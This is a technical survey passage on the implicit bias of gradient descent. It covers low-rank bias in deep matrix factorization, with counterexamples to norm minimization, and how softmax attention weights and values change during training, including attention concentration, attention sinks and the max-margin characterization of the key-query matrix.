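
### Experiments with few known entries

Arora and colleagues completed random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using full-width networks with two, three and four layers. The initial weights had standard deviation 0.001, and the step size was also 0.001. Networks of every depth recovered the matrix when many entries were known. When few entries were known, networks with three and four layers had much smaller errors than those with two.

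They then compared these solutions with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. When data are plentiful, that solution is the true matrix $W^*$, so a preference for low norm gives the same result as a preference for low rank. The comparison can distinguish the two only when the data are too scarce for minimizing the nuclear norm to recover $W^*$. With such scarce data, networks of all depths found matrices with larger nuclear norms than the minimum-norm solution, but with lower effective rank and smaller errors.

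Effective rank here means $\exp(-\sum_rp_r\log p_r)$, where $p_r$ is singular value $r$ divided by the sum of all singular values. It equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and $k$ for a matrix with $k$ equal nonzero singular values. Chou and colleagues used a slightly different definition, a ratio of norms.

Smaller steps made no noticeable difference. Dividing the initial weights by 2 and by 4 moved the two-layer solutions further toward low rank but did not affect the three-layer ones. One would expect the opposite if the extra nuclear norm came only from starting too far from zero. But the conjecture is about a limit, so no experiment with a fixed initialization can refute it.

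### A matrix whose norm must grow forever

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem in which low norm and low rank pull in opposite directions. Three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $-1$ for every $x$, so every exact solution has rank 2 and the product of its singular values is 1. The difference between the singular values is $|x|$.

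| unknown entry $x$ | singular values | nuclear norm | effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at $x=0$, and minimizing any other norm also keeps $x$ bounded. But the matrix approaches rank one only as $x$ goes to infinity.

Gradient flow on a balanced network with at least two layers often does the latter. The speed of a singular value contains the factor $\sigma^{2-2/L}$, which shrinks so quickly near zero that a positive singular value cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant of $W$ therefore never changes sign. Suppose it is positive at the start. With the loss $\ell=\tfrac12\left[(W_{12}-1)^2+(W_{21}-1)^2+W_{22}^2\right]$, each known entry is within $e=\sqrt{2\ell}$ of its target. A positive determinant means $xW_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}$,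 so once $e<1$,

$$|x|>\frac{(1-e)^2}{e}.$$

A loss of 0.005 requires $|x|>8.1$, and a loss of 0.00005 requires $|x|>98$. If the loss goes to zero, $|x|$ and every norm of $W$ go to infinity, while the distance from $W$ to the nearest rank-one matrix goes to zero.

For standard random initializations, the determinant is positive with probability 1/2, and shrinking the initial weights does not change its sign. If it starts negative, this argument gives no lower bound on $|x|$. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two layers starting at a multiple of the identity. For other cases they ran experiments, in which $x$ grew as the loss fell. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, and the biggest change came from adding a third layer.

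The unknown entry $x$ grows slowly. With two layers initialized at a small multiple of the identity, $W$ soon becomes nearly rank one, and gradient flow then gives $x\approx(6t)^{1/3}$. The entry reaches 10 at $t\approx170$, but 100 only at $t\approx170{,}000$.

The argument also works with finite norms. If the lower-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a matrix that fits exactly and has a nonnegative determinant must have $x\ge100$. The smallest nuclear norm among exact fits is still 2, at $x=0.01$. Razin and Cohen proved a general version, in which the lower bound on the norm decreases gradually as the known diagonal entry moves away from zero.

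These examples rule out the idea that gradient flow on a matrix factorization always minimizes some norm. They do not strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, because it assumes that a limit exists and compares only positive semidefinite matrices. When the known diagonal entry is 0, there is no limit. When it is 0.01, every positive semidefinite matrix that fits the known entries has $x\ge100$.

### Adding one rank at a time

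Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave both a formal counterexample and an explanation of what gradient flow does instead. As gradient flow leaves a saddle point, the fastest-growing direction soon dominates, just as it does near the origin. Here it is the top eigenvector of $-G$, the one with the largest eigenvalue. This suggests a simple algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning:

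1. Begin with $W=0$ and an empty $U$.
2. Compute $-G$. If it has no positive eigenvalue, stop, because $W$ already minimizes the loss among positive semidefinite matrices.
3. Otherwise, append a tiny column to $U$ along the top eigenvector of $-G$.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 2.

Each round raises the maximum rank by one. The earlier columns keep changing, whereas some older greedy methods fix each new direction and adjust only its coefficient.

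Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm in the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero. The proof requires that the largest eigenvalue of $-G$ at $W=0$ be positive and unique, and that the direction of the initial weights keep a nonvanishing component along its eigenvector. If the first round ends at an exact solution, gradient flow ends there too. For later rounds, they had to assume that the flow approaches each saddle point with a large enough component along the next top eigenvector. In simulations with a $20\times20$ matrix of rank 3 and 30% of its entries known, gradient descent came closer to the greedy path as the initial weights shrank.

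Their counterexample is a symmetric $4\times4$ matrix. Its upper-right block is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&R\\R&?\end{pmatrix},$$

the lower-left block is the transpose, and everything else is unknown. For $R=100$, this block is the $2\times2$ problem with diagonal entry 0.01, multiplied by 100 and with the diagonal positions swapped. The first round of the greedy algorithm ends at the rank-one matrix $uu^\top$ with $u=(1,R,1,R)$, which fits exactly and fills the question mark with $R^2=10{,}000$. Its nuclear norm is $2R^2+2=20{,}002$. A rank-two matrix that fills the question mark with 1 also fits, and has a nuclear norm of only $4R=400$. Both matrices are positive semidefinite, so this refutes the conjecture.

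How small the initialization must be to produce this result depends strongly on depth. At $W=0$, the two largest eigenvalues of $-G$ are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading component grows only slightly faster than the second. The same construction works with $R=2$, where the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56 and the nuclear norms are 10 and 8. The table gives the initial singular value of $W$ for which the second component is 0.01 when the first reaches 1, calculated with $G$ held constant.

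| | two layers | three layers |
|---|---|---|
| $R=2$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{-4}$ |
| $R=100$ | $10^{-201}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |

With $R=100$, a two-layer network would therefore not get close to the predicted solution in ordinary computer arithmetic. Li and colleagues proved that the first round also describes deeper networks whose weight matrices start as small multiples of the identity, and that the initial weights don't need to be nearly as small in those networks. This fits the experiments by Arora and colleagues, in which smaller initial weights changed the results for two layers but not for three.

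### What norms still explain

The counterexamples do not contradict the theorem for commuting measurements or its special case for diagonal networks. In some other problems, the solution with the smallest norm also has the lowest rank. For diagonal matrices, whose rank is the number of nonzero entries, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give an exact condition for this, stated in terms of vectors. Minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm recovers every vector with at most $s$ nonzero entries if and only if each nonzero $z$ with $Az=0$ has a smaller $\ell_1$ norm on any $s$ coordinates than on the rest. For general matrices, Arora and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of the conjecture for large numbers of measurements cover only cases where low norm and low rank coincide. Those proofs cannot show which of the two gradient descent favors.

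Gradient flow does not always find the minimum-rank solution either. Suppose the only data are the two diagonal entries of a $2\times2$ matrix, both equal to 1. If gradient flow starts from $\alpha I$, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero, so it ends at the identity, which has rank 2. The matrix with all entries equal to 1 also fits the data and has the same nuclear norm, 2, but its rank is 1. Arora and colleagues used a similar example to rule out a family of penalties that approximate rank more closely than the nuclear norm does. Greedy Low-Rank Learning does not settle this case, because the two largest eigenvalues of $-G$ are equal at the start.

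For these reasons, the path of training is a better guide than any single quantity that training might minimize. Even when the greedy description applies, it does not guarantee the lowest possible rank, since a round can end at a local minimum among matrices of its rank when another matrix of the same rank has lower loss. Low rank is still a useful approximate description, and it may extend beyond linear networks. Razin and Cohen found in experiments that gradient descent also favors low rank in tensor factorization, which replaces matrices with arrays of three or more dimensions and corresponds to a type of nonlinear network.

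### Noise and depth in recent work

Real data contain noise, which usually gives a low-rank matrix many small additional singular values. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) asked whether training still goes through low-rank stages when this noise is present. They considered gradient descent on a fully known matrix, which is the sum of a positive semidefinite true matrix with largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ and a symmetric noise matrix $E$. All layers start at the same small multiple of the identity.

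Without noise, the effective rank (here again the ratio of norms) rises in plateaus. Wang and Chou proved that with noise, the effective rank of $W$ during the plateau for rank $r$ differs from that of the true matrix's best rank-$r$ approximation by at most

$$\frac{2r\|E\|}{\lambda_1}$$

plus a term that small initial weights and a suitable stopping time can make small. Here $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of the noise. For a target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and noise of size 0.1, the bound at $r=2$ is 0.04, compared with an effective rank of 1.5.

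The plateau exists if the $r$-th and $(r+1)$-th eigenvalues are far enough apart and the initial weights and step size are small enough. Noise shifts when the plateau begins and ends, and the bounds on these shifts become large when the $(r+1)$-th eigenvalue is barely larger than the noise.

In this setting, the implicit bias appears only during a stage of training and does not select among final solutions. In the earlier two-layer example, the component of size 1 reached half its target at $t=3.45$, whereas a noise component of size 0.1 would take until $t=23$. Stopping between these times keeps most of the noise out, but longer training fits the noise too. Because the matrix is fully known, this result does not show how noise affects which of many exact completions gradient descent reaches.

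Greater depth may also reduce a model's ability to learn from new data. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) cites work by Shin and Yun from the same year that connects depth in matrix completion to both low-rank bias and this loss of plasticity. Small initial weights may not always be necessary for low rank. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a 2024 result in which normalizing the weights made the low-rank bias robust to their initial size. Like the other low-rank results the paper reviews, this one concerns gradient descent or gradient flow, not the optimizers that practitioners usually use.

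## How attention weights and values change together in training

A deep linear network multiplies trained matrices, and an attention head also multiplies trained quantities. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, and training changes both the vectors and their weights. The gradient for each factor contains the other, as in the two-weight network $uvx$, but the softmax changes how this affects training.

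### The gradient for one head

At position $i$, the head outputs $g_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$. Let $u_i=\partial L/\partial g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at that output. A value contributes to every position that attends to it, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}u_i .$$

The gradient for an attention weight is a single number,

$$b_{ij}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=u_i^\top v_j .$$

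The lower $b_{ij}$ is, the more position $i$ gains by attending to token $j$. The weights depend on the logits through the softmax, whose derivative is $\partial\alpha_{ij}/\partial s_{ik}=\alpha_{ij}(\delta_{jk}-\alpha_{ik})$, with $\delta_{jk}=1$ if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}}=\sum_jb_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}(\delta_{jk}-\alpha_{ik})=\alpha_{ik}\Big(b_{ik}-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}b_{ij}\Big).$$

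Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so a logit rises when its token's $b$ is below the attention-weighted mean and falls when it is above.

Take one position and two tokens with $b=(-1,1)$.

| attention weights | mean of $b$ | logit gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.02 and 0.02 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 and 0.02 |

In all three rows, gradient descent moves attention toward the first token. In the last row, the gradient is as small for a head saturated on the wrong token as it would be for one saturated on the right token.

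The logits depend on the key-query matrix $W=KQ^\top$. If $G=\partial L/\partial W$, gradient flow on the two factors is

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=-GQ,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=-G^\top K .$$

Therefore $K^\top K-Q^\top Q$ stays constant. The same conservation law holds for two-layer linear networks, and it also holds here because the softmax affects only $G$.

Other parts of the linear theory do not survive:

- **The attention weights sum to one.** The logit gradients at each position therefore sum to zero, and tokens compete. With equal weights and $b=(-3,-1)$, the second token's logit falls even though its value points in a useful direction, because the first token is more useful. In a linear network, both coefficients would grow.
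- **Gradients vanish at saturation.** Large singular values in a deep linear network grow faster than small ones, whereas a logit barely moves once its attention weight is close to 0 or 1.
- **The head is not homogeneous.** However large the logits become, the output cannot be longer than the longest value vector. To drive a logistic loss to zero, the values or the layers after them have to grow.

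### Mutual reinforcement

Agarwal and colleagues use these gradients to describe a feedback loop. Suppose token $j$ is unusually helpful to position $i$. Its logit rises, so position $i$ has more influence on the next update of $v_j$. That update moves $v_j$ against the error $u_i$, which lowers $b_{ij}$ and raises the logit again. The two-token example shows this loop when the values are the numbers 1 and −1 and $u=-1$. A small step of size $\eta$ raises each value by $\eta$ times its attention weight. With equal weights, the gap between the values stays the same, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it grows by $0.2\eta$.

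When several positions share a value, their errors can conflict. To first order, updating $v_j$ changes the loss at position $i$ by

$$-\eta\,\alpha_{ij}\sum_r\alpha_{rj}\,u_i^\top u_r .$$

If position $i$ is the main user of value $j$, updating that value changes the loss at $i$ by about $-\eta\,\alpha_{ij}^2\|u_i\|^2$. If other users have errors pointing the opposite way, the update can raise the loss at $i$. This conflict pushes training toward using different values for different groups of positions.

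Agarwal and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximization (EM), a classical method for fitting data with several clusters. EM alternates between dividing each data point's membership among the clusters and moving each cluster's center to the weighted average of its points. Attention weights correspond to the memberships, and values correspond to the centers. The analogy is loose because values move in response to errors instead of toward data points, and training updates the attention weights and values at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues present it as an interpretation and do not derive an objective that each step must improve. They give exact formulas for the gradients but do not prove where training ends.

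They also ran a test motivated by the analogy, in which a single head had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence. The sequence used eight symbols, and each symbol repeated with probability 0.3. After 1,000 steps, the EM-like version reached an average loss of 1.970 over five seeds, against 2.058 for ordinary gradient descent. The EM-like version took about 430 steps to match gradient descent's final loss.

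However, the two versions differed only in the learning rate for the values, which was 0.1 in the EM-like version and 0.01 in the ordinary one. All other learning rates were 0.01. Guessing uniformly among eight symbols gives a loss of $\ln8\approx2.079$, so the slower version had barely begun to learn. The experiment shows that faster value updates helped on this task within 1,000 steps, but it does not test the EM interpretation against a simpler explanation, such as a learning rate that was too low. A third version with a learning rate of 0.1 for every parameter would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

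### Which part learns first

Agarwal and colleagues also claim that attention often settles early while the values continue to improve. The gradients make this possible because the logits stop changing once all tokens with substantial weight have about the same $b$, but the values keep changing as long as errors remain.

At the start of training, the gradients suggest that the values learn before the attention weights. If all values are near zero, so are all the $b_{ij}$, and the logits receive almost no gradient. The values can still learn, because their gradient depends on the errors and not on their own size. Training can start to shift attention between tokens only after their values differ.

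Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested whether attention or values change first on a simple task. The task is to detect whether a sequence contains a target symbol, whose identity must be learned from labeled examples. Their model has one attention logit and one output weight per symbol. The output weights combine the value matrix and the final linear layer, so they act as the values here. When the logits and output weights were trained together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the target symbol's output weight separated from the others first. Attention began to change noticeably at step 31 and was nearly saturated at step 127.

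Symbol frequencies explain why. If all weights start at zero and attention is uniform, the first gradient step raises each symbol's output weight in proportion to its average share of the positive examples. The target appears only in positive examples, while other symbols also appear in negative ones. In the paper's setup, half the examples are positive, and the target's output weight rises about twice as much as any other. The next attention step can use this difference.

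Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a model can reach any desired accuracy when trained with one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, then further training of the output weights. If training instead starts with one attention step from uniform attention, the error stays above a fixed level for at least one target symbol, however well the output weights train afterward. Training only the attention or only the output weights also fails for some target. The table gives averages from their experiments over 50 random starts.

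| what trains, in order | training loss | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| attention only | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| output only | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| one attention step, then output | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| one output step, then one attention step | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| one output step, one attention step, then output | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| both together | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Output weights also moved first on their five other tasks. Their lead was only brief on "even pairs", which amounts to checking whether a sequence's first and last symbols are equal. Attention soon caught up on that task and saturated before the output weights finished. On the symbol-detection task, attention and the output weights finished together. Attention can therefore settle first, as Agarwal and colleagues claim, but it did not start learning first on any of these tasks.

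The benefit of training the output first was less clear on one task, in which a model with four heads had to detect two symbols at once. Training attention alone reached an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the three-stage schedule and 0.99 for joint training. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights may already favor a target symbol, which gives attention a useful gradient from the start.

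Earlier results from Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, are consistent with this. They studied translation models that combined attention with recurrent networks. Even with attention frozen at uniform weights, the models learned which input words predict which output words. In a copying task, they removed this information by making every input a reordering of the same 40 words. Across 20 seeds, training sometimes failed on these inputs, but it always succeeded when each input used 40 words drawn from a set of 60.

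Two theorems describe joint training in one-layer transformers:

- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, trained the query, key and value matrices together with a linear layer. The linear layer first learns to classify every training example correctly while attention barely changes. Both parts then evolve together, and the loss becomes small.
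- Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analyzed even pairs. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the linear layer's score for the first token is of order $\eta t$, while differences between attention logits are of order $\eta^2t^2$, which is smaller early in training. Later, attention stays nearly fixed and the linear layer approaches the maximum-margin direction for the outputs that attention produces.

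In the result by Huang and colleagues, attention stops changing late in training partly because of their training schedule. After the early phase, they divide attention's step size by a large constant but leave the linear layer's step size unchanged. Their theorem also covers only a limited training time, so it does not prove that attention stays fixed forever.

### When attention ends on one token

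Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, proved a result about the limit of joint training. Their model keeps only the last step of a head. It has $p$ value vectors $v_j$ and one logit $s_j$ for each, all trained as free parameters, and outputs $g=\sum_j\alpha_jv_j$. A fixed vector $\beta_*$ determines the desired direction through the logistic loss

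$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta_*^\top g}\right).$$

Let $c_j=\beta_*^\top v_j$ be the token score, which measures how much token $j$ would help if it received all the attention. The gradient at the output is $u=-h\beta_*$, where $h=1/(1+e^{\beta_*^\top g})$, so $b_j=-hc_j$. Inserting this into the general gradients gives

$$\frac{dc_j}{dt}=h\,\|\beta_*\|^2\alpha_j,\qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt}=h\,\alpha_j\Big(c_j-\sum_k\alpha_kc_k\Big).$$

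Both right-hand sides have a positive sign. Some of the paper's printed equations have a minus sign, but the derivation in its appendix gives the positive signs used here.

The theorem assumes that all logits start at zero and all token scores start at different values. Under gradient flow:

1. The tokens keep their initial order. A token with a higher starting score always has a higher score and, after the start, a larger attention weight.
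2. The gap between any two token scores keeps growing.
3. The loss goes to zero.
4. The attention weight of the token with the highest starting score goes to 1, and all other weights go to 0.

Nothing in the loss requires this concentration. With attention fixed at equal weights, growing values could also drive the loss to zero.

The proof compares pairs of tokens. Let $A=\sum_ke^{s_k}$. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the equations above give

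$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-s_j}-e^{-s_i}\right)=\frac hA\,(c_i-c_j),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(c_i-c_j)=h\,\|\beta_*\|^2(\alpha_i-\alpha_j).$$

If token $i$ starts with the higher score, the first equation makes its logit the larger one. The second equation then widens the gap between the scores, so neither the logit difference nor the score difference can return to zero.

The strength of the effect depends on the total $H(t)=\int_0^th$. For $\|\beta_*\|=1$, with token 1 starting highest and $\delta$ the smallest initial gap between scores, Varre and colleagues showed that

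$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_1}\le\frac{1}{1+\delta H(t)/p}.$$

We still need to show that $H$ grows without limit. The top score cannot stay bounded, because $h$ would then stay above some positive number and the score would rise at a rate of at least $h/p$ forever. Since the top score rises at a rate of at most $h$, $H$ must go to infinity too. $H$ grows like $\log t$.

### How slowly attention concentrates

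An example with two tokens is enough to show the rate. The values are scalars that start at 1 and 0, the attention weights start equal, and $\beta_*=1$. Integrating the equations numerically gives the following path.

| $t$ | attention weights | values | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 2.36 and 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.93 and 0.07 | 4.74 and 1.17 | 0.011 |
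| 10,000 | 0.985 and 0.015 | 9.33 and 1.32 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.994 and 0.006 | 13.9 and 1.37 | 0.000001 |

The second token's value increases too, but never exceeds about 1.45. Varre and colleagues proved in general that only the top token's score grows without bound.

A conserved quantity explains the slow rate. In this example, the equations for the two gaps imply that

$$(v_1-v_2)^2-4\sinh^2\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}$$

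is constant. It replaces the linear network's conservation law, under which two layers grow by comparable amounts. Here the value gap $D=v_1-v_2$ grows roughly like $\log t$, while the logit gap grows only like $2\log D$. The second attention weight therefore shrinks like $1/(\log t)^2$. Late in training, attention looks frozen while the values continue to grow, even though the theorem says that it is still moving toward a single token.

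### Squared error and the linear comparison

With squared error, attention concentrates only partially. If the target output of the two-token head is 1, gradient flow follows the same path through the weights and values as before, but at a different speed, and stops where the output reaches 1. At that point, the attention weights are 0.60 and 0.40 and the values are 1.43 and 0.36. If the target is 5, gradient flow stops further along the path, with weights 0.94 and 0.06.

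Varre and colleagues proved the general version for values that start at zero and attention weights that start at different levels. The error shrinks exponentially, so the factor replacing $h$ has a finite total and the logits remain finite. They concluded that slower convergence should produce more concentration. A higher condition number means that some directions learn much more slowly than others. In experiments on regression problems with condition numbers from 1 to 5, training was slower and attention more concentrated at higher condition numbers.

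Removing the softmax from the logistic example gives a linear network, $g=a_1v_1+a_2v_2$, with trainable coefficients $a_j$ in place of attention weights. From the same starting values, $v=(1,0)$ and $a=(0.5,0.5)$, gradient flow gives $dv/dt=ha$ and $da/dt=hv$, so $v+a$ grows along its initial direction $(1.5,0.5)$ while $v-a$ shrinks. The coefficients approach a ratio of 3 to 1, whereas the softmax weights approach 1 and 0.

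In both models, the matrix of values approaches rank one when the loss is logistic. In the linear network, the matrix's dominant input direction depends on the initial weights and usually involves several coordinates. With softmax, that direction always ends up along a single coordinate, so attention selects a single token, but this does not make the output vector sparse.

Training the values and logits jointly matters here. When the prediction head is fixed, training can change how attention weights the tokens but not the tokens' scores. Varre and colleagues also replaced the softmax in their simulations. Applying a sigmoid or ReLU to each logit separately, without making the results sum to one, did not produce the same concentration. Dividing squared logits by their sum could produce it, but dividing the logits themselves by their sum did not. Normalization thus creates competition between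 tokens, but the strength of that competition depends on the function being normalized.

Two simplifications limit the theorem. The logits are free parameters, whereas a real head computes them from keys and queries that many positions share. And the loss gradient always points along a fixed direction, $\beta_*$. The regression experiments with higher condition numbers still show concentration even though the gradient direction is not fixed, but the proof does not cover them.

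### Attention sinks

Trained language models often contain attention sinks, tokens that receive most of a head's attention almost regardless of their content. The sink is usually the first token. Varre and colleagues suggest that joint training helps create sinks. If every position needs an output in the same direction, each position's attention moves toward the token with the highest initial score, and all positions end up attending to the same token.

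They tested this with two-layer transformers on short sequences of random tokens. Each sequence ended with a cue that identified an earlier token, and the model had to predict the token that had followed that earlier one. A head counted as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 90% of its attention at positions where the next token was random. Attention functions with positive weights that sum to one, including softmax, generally produced more sink heads than functions that were unnormalized or allowed negative weights.

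The loss also mattered. When it excluded predictions at the random positions, almost no sinks formed with any attention function. The theorem does not predict sinks in that case, because those positions provide no gradient. But the result also fits another explanation, that sinks are useful because they let a head contribute nothing at positions where it has no task.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that such a function can make sinks unavoidable. The task is to output the average of the earlier tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. In a deeper model, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink. Sinks on this task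 are not an implicit bias, because every accurate softmax model must have one.

Varre and colleagues compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and the other with unnormalized sigmoid attention. The models' developers had matched their hyperparameters and training compute. On 1,000 text samples, the average share of attention that each head gave to its most-attended token was clearly higher in the softmax model. This supports the importance of normalization, but it does not show whether sinks come from an implicit bias or a need to switch heads off, because both explanations predict the difference. The shares also measure concentration on any token, not specifically on a sink.

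In the theorem, the favored token's score grows without limit. By contrast, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sink tokens that receive high attention but have small value outputs, as one would expect if sinks switch heads off. This is evidence against applying the theorem directly to those sinks, though the same competition between tokens could still affect how they form.

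Neither result explains where sinks appear. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models with about a billion parameters each and found no first-token sinks in their first two layers at any point in training. It suggests, without developing the idea mathematically, that a sink becomes useful only after earlier attention layers have mixed information between tokens.

Concentrated attention can make a model less robust even when it leaves training accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, Varre and colleagues built a classification task in which any single token reveals the correct label, so every attention pattern can solve it. Softmax models with one layer and one head still concentrated their attention. Replacing the most-attended token with one from another class could easily reverse their predictions, even though every other token still indicated the original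 label. The effect weakened with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

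## Which tokens attention selects when the prediction head is fixed

When attention weights and values train together, each token's usefulness keeps changing. A simpler line of theory fixes usefulness in advance and trains only the key-query matrix. Its central results come from *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023).

An input consists of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, a query vector $z$ (in self-attention, one of the tokens) and a label $y=\pm1$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the model computes

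$$f=v^\top\sum_t\alpha_tx_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t^\top Wz}}{\sum_re^{x_r^\top Wz}} .$$

The vector $v$ combines the value matrix with a final linear layer and stays fixed during training. The score of token $t$ is $c_t=y\,v^\top x_t$, so $yf=\sum_t\alpha_tc_t$ is a weighted average of the scores. With scores 2, 1 and 0, equal attention gives $yf=1$, and full attention to the first token gives $yf=2$. Any loss that decreases in $yf$ is therefore lowest when the optimal token, the one with the highest score, gets all the attention.

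With a fixed head, attention concentrates on one token because every other distribution of attention has a higher loss, so this concentration is not an implicit bias. In the joint model of Varre and colleagues, by contrast, spread-out attention could represent the same predictor. Many matrices $W$ select the optimal tokens when the head is fixed, and the implicit bias determines which of them training approaches.

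### Why the key-query matrix grows and acquires a margin

The softmax never gives a token exactly all the attention, so no finite $W$ reaches the lowest possible loss. To approach it, the optimal token's logit must exceed the others by ever larger amounts. Write this lead over token $t$ of input $i$ as

$$m_{it}=(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-x_{it})^\top Wz_i .$$

Once nearly all attention is on the optimal tokens, $\alpha_{it}\approx e^{-m_{it}}$. A first-order expansion of a loss $\ell$ then shows how far the total loss lies above its lower limit:

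$$\sum_i\sum_{t\ne\mathrm{opt}}\left|\ell'(c_{i,\mathrm{opt}})\right|\,(c_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-c_{it})\,e^{-m_{it}} .$$

Apart from the positive factors, this is the exponential loss of a linear classifier. Its weights are the entries of $W$, and its signed points are the matrices $(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-x_{it})z_i^\top$. The factors only shift each exponent by a constant, which becomes negligible as the leads grow. As in logistic regression, the limiting direction should therefore maximize the margin, which here is the smallest lead for a given norm of $W$. The corresponding support-vector problem is

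$$\min_W\|W\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-x_{it})^\top Wz_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } t\ne\mathrm{opt}.$$

The exponential comes from the softmax, so the loss does not need an exponential tail. Even the linear loss $\ell(u)=-u$ works, although it would be useless for training an ordinary linear classifier.

The argument needs a matrix that satisfies the constraints, and Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that one exists for almost all datasets if the tokens have at least $\max(T-1,n)$ entries, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The harder problem is that the argument starts by assuming attention has already found the optimal tokens.

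### Two norms for the same constraints

We can avoid this problem by studying the best possible weights instead of the weights an algorithm finds. Let $W_R$ minimize the loss among all matrices with $\|W\|_F\le R$. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that as $R$ goes to infinity, $W_R/R$ converges to the direction of the support-vector solution. The theorem requires a unique optimal token in each input, support-vector constraints that some $W$ satisfies, and a smooth, strictly decreasing loss.

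They then did the same for separate key and query matrices, under the bound $\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2\le2R$. Here $KQ^\top/R$ approaches the solutions of a problem that has the same constraints but minimizes the nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$. This problem also limits the rank of $W$ to the number of columns in $K$ and $Q$.

The nuclear norm appears because of an identity:

$$\min_{KQ^\top=W}\tfrac12\left(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2\right)=\|W\|_* .$$

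To derive it, take a singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$. The sum of the singular values is the trace of $U^\top WV$, so for any factorization,

$$\|W\|_*=\operatorname{tr}\left(U^\top KQ^\top V\right)\le\|U^\top K\|_F\,\|V^\top Q\|_F\le\|K\|_F\,\|Q\|_F\le\tfrac12\left(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2\right).$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, and the third is the matrix version of $a^2+b^2\ge2ab$. Choosing $K=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $Q=V\Sigma^{1/2}$ makes all three equalities if $K$ and $Q$ have enough columns. Equality holds throughout exactly when $K^\top K=Q^\top Q$, the balance condition for a two-layer linear network.

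Two inputs with two tokens each are enough to separate the norms. Let the queries be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the optimal token differ from the other one by $(1,0.5)$ in the first input and by $(1,-0.5)$ in the second. The solutions are

$$W_F=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.8\\0.4&-0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_*=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Frobenius norm | nuclear norm | rank |
|---|---|---|---|
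| $W_F$ | 1.26 | 1.70 | 2 |
| $W_*$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

$W_*$ uses only the token coordinate that distinguishes the optimal tokens in both inputs. $W_F$ also uses the second coordinate, with opposite signs for the two queries.

However, low rank alone is weak evidence for the nuclear norm. Tarzanagh and colleagues showed that the solutions of both problems have rank at most $n$, because any part of $W$ that acts outside the span of the queries adds to the norm without affecting a constraint. Both solutions are therefore low-rank when there are few inputs and the token vectors are long.

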